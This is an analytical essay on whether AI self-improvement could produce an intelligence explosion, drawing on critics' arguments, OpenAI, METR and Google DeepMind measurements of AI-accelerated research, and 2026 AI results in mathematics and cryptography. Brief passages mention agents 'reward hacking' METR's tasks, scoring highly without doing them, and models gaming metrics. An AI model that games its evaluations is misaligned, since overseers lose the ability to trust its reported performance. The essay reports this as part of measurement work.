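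Physical limits and high costs seriously constrain loops that depend on better chips or more of them. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints do less to slow a software loop on existing chips, at least until the software uses those chips nearly as well as possible.

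Thorstad's last general argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. The growth model also doesn't require intelligence to double, because extra copies of an equally clever AI count as more research labour. Thorstad's argument is stronger if, as Tadepalli holds, greater numbers cannot make up for a lack of ability.

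Thorstad then examines two well-known defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, yet he helped to produce the computer while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

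Bostrom's case for an explosion required AI's resistance to improvement to fall as its intelligence rose. To support this, he supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold rise in chip research contradicts the assumption of constant effort. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight could produce superintelligence, but Thorstad objects that Bostrom is restating the hope without giving evidence for it.

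Both criticisms are convincing, but the case for a strong loop now depends on estimates of r rather than on Turing or a misreading of Moore's law. Those estimates are poor, but they come from measurements. Thorstad himself accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI models quickly, and in ways that matter for safety. Both can be true, as in the fading loop with an r of 0.7.

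### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic about the loop's strength than the simple compute correction would suggest. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. At a fifth of the required strength, an initial improvement of 100 units might lead to another 20, then 4, then 0.8, and the total would never exceed 125. AI would be helping to improve AI, but progress would still depend on a steady supply of new chips, money and people.

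Scarce compute cannot explain all of this gap. Cutting r to a third leaves it between 0.4 and 0.63, so the loop would need to be only 1.6 to 2.5 times stronger. Naam's estimate must also rest on other factors. He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive scores translate into much smaller practical gains, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far.

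AI progress requires more and more research, but that alone doesn't show that the loop is weak. Chipmakers also needed more and more research, and their output grew even faster. The lack of acceleration so far is also weak evidence, because even proponents of the intelligence explosion argument expect most of the acceleration to come after AI has taken over the research.

Naam's figure matters most if the strength of the loop stays roughly where it is. Cunningham and colleagues also place the loop below the threshold, but they think it is getting stronger. If each new model takes over more of the research, a fivefold gap measured in 2026 could close even if ideas remain just as hard to find. But the gap could last for many years if the remaining tasks are the ones that AI does badly.

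Naam admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he calls for better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, describes himself as agnostic and notes that the essay makes many assumptions. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

### The shortage of data for open-ended skills

AI progress requires training data as well as research labour and chips. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this shortage with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training data is much harder to create for skills whose results are slow to appear or difficult to judge, such as running a company or choosing a promising line of research.

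Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the dispute over how much a shortage of data matters. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks the shortage affects AI research itself. Good researchers sense which ideas will work and know how to coordinate dozens of projects and keep enormous computing clusters running. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, describes the job aloud and answers the AI's questions. Even then, he suspects that collecting enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays would stretch the takeoff over several more years.

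Peter McIntyre already faces a version of this problem. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks AI companies use to train their models. One set teaches models to resist malicious instructions that attackers hide in the text the models read. Designing these tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. He says trying to go faster would produce "slop".

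Davidson expects AI companies to overcome the shortage of data. They already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and one guess is that they devote about a fifth of their compute to producing more. He also expects AI researchers to find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. People show that such learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas the self-driving car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Those 20 hours don't include the roughly 16 years the teenager has already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but even 16 years of experience is little data by the standards of a modern AI model.

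More money makes it possible to hire the best experts, but not to create more of them quickly. It also does little to shorten tasks whose success takes years to judge. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because a car cannot safely learn by crashing millions of times.

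The strength of the software loop depends largely on whether AI can learn to do AI research from quick tests. Many research results are easy to check, because an agent can change a training method and see whether the model improves. If such tests are enough, AI could automate its own research while it was still poor at law or management, and then look for better ways to learn those skills. Reed objects that the research also needs judgement that no quick test can teach.

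### Patel's replies to the sceptics

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a podcast episode from 24 November, Patel (2026) answered comments on an essay in which he had made that forecast. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, said that nothing he saw there resembled Patel's account. Patel largely agreed about current models, which he considers worse than people at almost everything. He points out that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos.

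For his argument to work, AI has to become very good at only one job, machine-learning research. If it does, he thinks AI could advance as much in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 is still a narrow system by his standards, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. Another advance of that size would therefore improve AI's work in many fields, including those where nobody had trained it to do research.

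Cindy Wu, another critic, objected that someone first has to decide what counts as improvement. A model can learn to raise almost any score without gaining the ability the score is meant to measure, and turning a vague goal into a reliable test is much of the work of building AI. Patel answered with tests he considers hard to fake. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is also what pretraining is meant to improve. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open problems in mathematics it can solve, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

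He added that good learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many other fields. These examples are good evidence that a general method can come from a narrow test, but weaker evidence that the next method developed on one will spread, because they were chosen after they had succeeded, and many methods that did well on a narrow test never spread.

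Patel had paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared the public datasets and network designs developers used for pretraining between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. This doesn't necessarily support the sceptics, because the data had improved mainly through researchers getting better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so an AI that automated their work could do them too.

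The study is a good answer to the claim that pretraining depends on outside experts, but it doesn't address McIntyre's problem, because his experts design tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel takes that problem seriously, and in Transformer's article he suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field they are to master. The two positions are compatible only if automated researchers find a way to learn from much less of it.

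### What divides Kokotajlo and Erdil

Three days after answering his critics, Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who had helped to estimate r in 2024. According to Patel, they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

Erdil attributes most of the difference to the software loop, which would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. His own 2024 estimates illustrate why someone could find an r above 1 and still be doubtful. They come from fields in which compute was growing, so they cannot be used to determine how long r would stay above 1 once that growth stopped.

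Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about when AI companies will fully automate their research. Erdil's median date is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo leans towards 2027. This difference would matter even if they agreed about everything that happens afterwards, because an explosion before 2029 requires both early automation and a strong loop. Suppose, for illustration, that one person sees a 75% chance of automation in time and a 70% chance that an explosion would then follow quickly enough. The combined probability is 53%. Someone who puts those chances at 35% and 50% gets 18%. Two people can therefore reach very different forecasts without either thinking the other's absurd.

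Kokotajlo also expects many weaknesses of current AI, including its need for so much data, to "melt away" fairly quickly once automated research speeds up. Erdil, by contrast, treats the supply of real-world data as one of the things that would limit the loop.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 differ enough to provide an early test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

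## What measurements inside AI companies show

The companies that build AI have better evidence of how much it now speeds up AI research than historical data on chess programs and computer vision can provide. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and Google DeepMind reported on its own rate of progress. OpenAI's most detailed figures cover how much of the work agents do and how often they succeed. METR and Google DeepMind tried to measure how fast the resulting models improve, which is closer to what the argument about the loop depends on.

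### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. One in ten used more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

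OpenAI's September report also added up how long the agents ran. Before June, their total was lower than the hours worked by people. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for each human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. Ten hours spent pursuing a mistake add as much to the total as ten hours spent finding a better training method.

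OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, while technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the work throughout.

Some of the most persuasive evidence is informal. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and as far as the company knows, they did not take their questions to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for struggling experimenters saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These declines suggest that researchers were getting at least some useful answers from AI agents.

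The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments anyway.

### Success on delegated tasks

OpenAI's November report estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference software, which serves a finished model to its users.

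The average success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate as well as on the agents' ability. If a laboratory delegated only monitoring and inference code, with those two success rates, its overall rate would be 52% if half the tasks were monitoring and 30% if a tenth were, even with equally good agents. The rate will rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent, and it will fall if they delegate more ambitious work. OpenAI observed researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over the year, which suggests that the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved.

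Another weakness of the success rates in the September report is that an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out every case in which that system was uncertain. If those cases mostly had no clear result, the published rates mainly cover work with clearer outcomes.

An agent with an unaided success rate of 46% can still save a researcher substantial time. Suppose a task takes her three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, she does the whole task herself. At a 23% success rate she spends 2.8 hours per task on average, which saves her little time. At 46% she spends 2.1 hours and works about 1.4 times as fast. At 79% she would work more than two and a half times as fast. This assumes that she always notices a failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing she can use. In practice she can often rescue a failing attempt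 by stepping in. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at any company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

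METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how much the estimate depends on the method.

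| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, the index rose about as much in one year as it previously would have in two. METR found a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

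The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

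METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

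Readers cannot check the most important parts of this and have little besides METR's word for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers.

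METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

The redactions matter because Anthropic had given the public a less worrying impression than it gave METR. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of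 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

News coverage tended to present the finding as broader than it was. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks reflects broader real-world ability.

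### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

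In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, but both statements could be true of the same models. The index's steady rate of increase is evidence against acceleration, but AI would still be a major factor in the gains if it supplied much of the extra effort that a laboratory needs to keep its pace as ideas get harder to find.

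An executive also has reasons to talk up the company's technology in an interview, and a company worried about regulation has reasons to play down self-improvement in a report. Google DeepMind did not let any outside group examine its data the way METR examined Anthropic's, so neither statement can be compared with an independent estimate.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

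AI can multiply one part of a researcher's work without doing much for the rest. METR (2026) examined in July what an eightfold increase in code would imply about research at Anthropic. In the simplest model it used, a researcher's total output grows by:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. If coding took a quarter of the time, the uplift would be 1.7.

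METR estimated an uplift from coding agents above 2 in every standard economic model it tried, and help with other tasks would add to that. But it had to assume that each line of code was as good and did as much as one written before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the true value of M is 4 and the uplift in the simplest model falls to 2.

Even a large uplift for researchers produces a smaller one for AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, traced the steps backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is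 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the two as equally important, which means that labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Applying these assumptions to several rates of progress gives:

| Overall AI progress | Software progress required | Research labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
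| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The table, read from right to left, shows how a large increase in activity can speed up progress only modestly. Eight times as much code might mean 2.8 times as much research labour, which would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, agents would have to speed up most of the other work as well.

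Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times as much labour as before. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks it may now take about ten times as much. By this she means a researcher who thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times from internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

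The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different guess about how much experiments matter would change Cotra's figure a lot. Staff estimates are also unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

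An experiment would be better than a survey, but it has become hard to run. METR had been comparing how long software developers took to do tasks with and without AI. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026 many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It believed that AI was helping developers more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

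OpenAI qualified its own counts of code and experiments by warning that, as agents take over more work, the tasks they do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. Compute may also become a tighter limit as others ease. A company that removed only the limit on coding would never get far down the right-hand column of Cotra's table.

### Research with no answer key

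Most of the work that remains for people is hard to score. In "shadow evaluations", agents take on a research question that human researchers have also answered, and those researchers judge the agents' paper. The researchers rejected the agents' papers on two questions from NeurIPS 2026, the latest edition of a leading machine-learning conference.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be strict with a paper that takes a different approach from their own. But the format tests skills that benchmarks usually leave out. The agents must decide which experiments would settle the question, notice when a result is not convincing, and persuade an expert. An agent could do well on every coding task in such a project and still fail at the project as a whole.

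METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

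Designing useful evaluations is a normal part of AI research, because developers need tests to tell which of two models is better. If no model can yet design one, people still have to define what the loop improves. The result on philosophy is less directly relevant, but it suggests that the weakness extends beyond one kind of task.

The same division appears in data from outside the companies. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark it ran without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

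### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

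METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common mistakes about what a time horizon means. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and an agent usually finishes them much faster. The agent's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a long task, each step depends on what the previous steps revealed, as when fixing a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

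The horizon grew exponentially for several years and, according to Newsroom America, has recently been doubling every four months. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in one year and to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, in two.

This growth is one reason measurement is getting harder. A test can locate the point where an agent fails half the time only if it contains enough tasks that the agent fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which are expensive to create. If three experts attempt a task that takes two working weeks, METR has to pay for 240 hours of work to get one data point, and some of the experts may not finish.

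Open-ended tasks also take more work to score, because people have to read and judge every attempt. Automatic scores need checking too, so METR's reviewers look through suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. Benchmarks inside companies can also become too easy. METR noted that those in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right. Once that happens, even a large improvement barely changes the score.

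### Naam's comparison and the replies to it

In November, Ramez Naam, who had argued that the feedback loop is much too weak to sustain itself, compared time horizons on benchmarks with those for work inside companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. At those ratios, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 hours on a benchmark would have a horizon of 23 to 29 minutes on in-house work.

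METR's explanations of its method suggest why such a gap should exist. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a company's code. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even when it is too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

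However, part of the gap may come from differences in whose time is used to measure task length. The people who set METR's human times resemble new employees or freelancers who have never seen the project. If a newcomer needs eight hours for a job that an experienced employee does in two, the job counts as eight hours on the benchmark but two in the office. That alone would make the benchmark horizon look four times as long, even though the agent's ability is the same.

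The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. Suppose agents in two settings succeed half the time on 160-minute tasks, but reach 80% success at 40 minutes in the first setting and at 10 minutes in the second. Their 50% horizons are identical, but their 80% horizons differ by a factor of four. In-house success rates are likely to rise slowly as tasks get shorter, as in the second setting, because tasks of the same length include both easy and hard kinds of work. For instance, OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring than at inference code, so they may complete a long monitoring task but fail a short inference-code task.

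A defender of the intelligence explosion could also reply that the ratio matters less than how fast the in-house horizon grows. If it doubled every four months, a 41-fold gap would mean a delay of about 21 months. Naam's comparison would then change the date at which AI takes over research, but not the rest of the argument. OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which shows that in-house performance is improving, but two data points on one kind of task cannot establish a doubling time.

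These replies don't fully explain the gap. Even if the units explained a factor of four and the slope of the curve another factor of four, benchmark horizons would still be at least twice as long as in-house ones. Naam's warning is a good one for anyone forecasting the automation of AI research by extending METR's line to a month or a year.

### Readings that fit the evidence

These figures show that AI already contributes to AI research and that the loop does not yet run without people. OpenAI's researchers leave nearly half of a class of three-hour tasks to agents, which they would not do if the agents had no effect. At Google DeepMind, people still contribute to or steer most code changes. Between no contribution and full automation, at least two accounts of AI's role remain plausible.

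On one reading, agents now supply so much research labour that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. METR's judgement supports this. If so, Google DeepMind's index stayed steady because its agents were weaker, its staff relied on them less, or the index failed to capture the change. This reading is largely compatible with agents failing at open-ended tasks, because people can do the judging while agents do a growing share of everything else.

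In the other, progress has accelerated mainly on tasks that computers can check, because developers learned to train for them. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming would rise quickly, open-ended research would lag, and some companies would see little change in their overall index. This fits Epoch AI's findings and the lower estimate of 1.4 times for all developers. It fits less well with METR's view that AI causes most of the ongoing acceleration, but METR could not publish its reasons.

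Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's work strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is both better at this research and improving faster than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards if the stock of chips stays fixed.

He explains the difference by dividing the loop into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step, because a moderate rise in ability produced a lot of extra labour. He thinks they strengthen the case for the third a little, because some recent gains came simply from finding that reinforcement learning worked so well. He sees only a minor change in the case for the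 second step, which is the one that scarce compute could weaken. If labour had already doubled the speed of progress without faster growth in compute, the strictest view of compute bottlenecks would be wrong, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

Even the first part of that conclusion depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If compute and labour have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. On the assumptions behind Cotra's table, Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration requires software to improve 2.8 times as fast, which is above that limit. The 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers requires a 1.8-fold improvement in speed, which is within it.

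Cotra goes further, concluding that if faster research keeps producing AI that makes research faster still, a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks the report points to a very short timetable, and notes that many well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That his forecast was too low is a reason to take faster progress seriously. But the extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and METR's public figures compare only two periods. Those figures support an estimate that progress sped up, but two periods are far too few to determine whether it is still speeding up.

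## How far beyond human ability AI could go

However fast AI improves, it must eventually reach a limit, and the fourth step of the argument is that this limit is far above human ability. The limit differs from task to task. A careful ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so AI can't play it any better, but the best chess programs can beat every grandmaster. The argument therefore holds only if machines can go well beyond the human brain and important tasks leave them room to do so.

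### The limits of a brain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the brain's hardware with a computer's. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor completes billions of cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Signal speed also limits size. If signals must travel between any two parts of a system within five milliseconds, a brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, but a computer could span 1,000 kilometres. A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts from food. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

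Today's AI uses little of this speed advantage. Processors are about ten million times as fast as neurons, but each agent in the Navier–Stokes project produced about 41 tokens per second, roughly twelve times the speed of ordinary speech. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by running tens of billions of them at once, and it learns from far less data than today's AI does.

AI companies already make more use of two other advantages. Each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes. The copies can divide up a problem and share what they find, and developers can train a later model on all the copies' successful attempts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

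Bostrom also gave an evolutionary reason to doubt that people are near the top of the scale of possible intelligence. Our ancestors built a technological civilisation almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they became clever enough to do it, so people probably have close to the minimum intelligence it requires. This argument shows that the human level is not special, but not how much a higher level would achieve. The results of 2026 provide more direct evidence.

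### Cryptography and mathematics in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the American standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

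The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised the agents on things like keeping track of their ideas. The key idea came from two agents working together. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. Earlier research had proved that an attack would be possible if a certain hidden symmetry could be found efficiently, and Claude found one that the experts had missed.

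Mathematics has produced larger surprises. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, which, as Plus Maths explains, means they predict that some quantities can become infinite at a particular place and time. OpenAI also translated its 166-page proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that this translation would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI needed 17. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook, and it compares hours of human labour with the elapsed time of a computer system. But there is other evidence that AI can do this kind of work much faster than people. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce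 the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a community of mathematicians had been working towards since 2024.

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. In 2026, one version of Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says this was a by-product of an unsuccessful attempt to solve the whole problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros lie within a narrower band but not necessarily all on the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

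*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the main idea of the claimed proof. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a statement similar to the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, using polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step of imitating the repetition through a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another.

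The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accept it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. By 25 November, a group at Anthropic and Claude had shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

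Although the proof was correct, nobody could explain it from beginning to end two days after its release, not even Alpöge, according to Maier. A version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on the Lean code for thirteen statements. Some mathematicians objected strongly. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer this at all.

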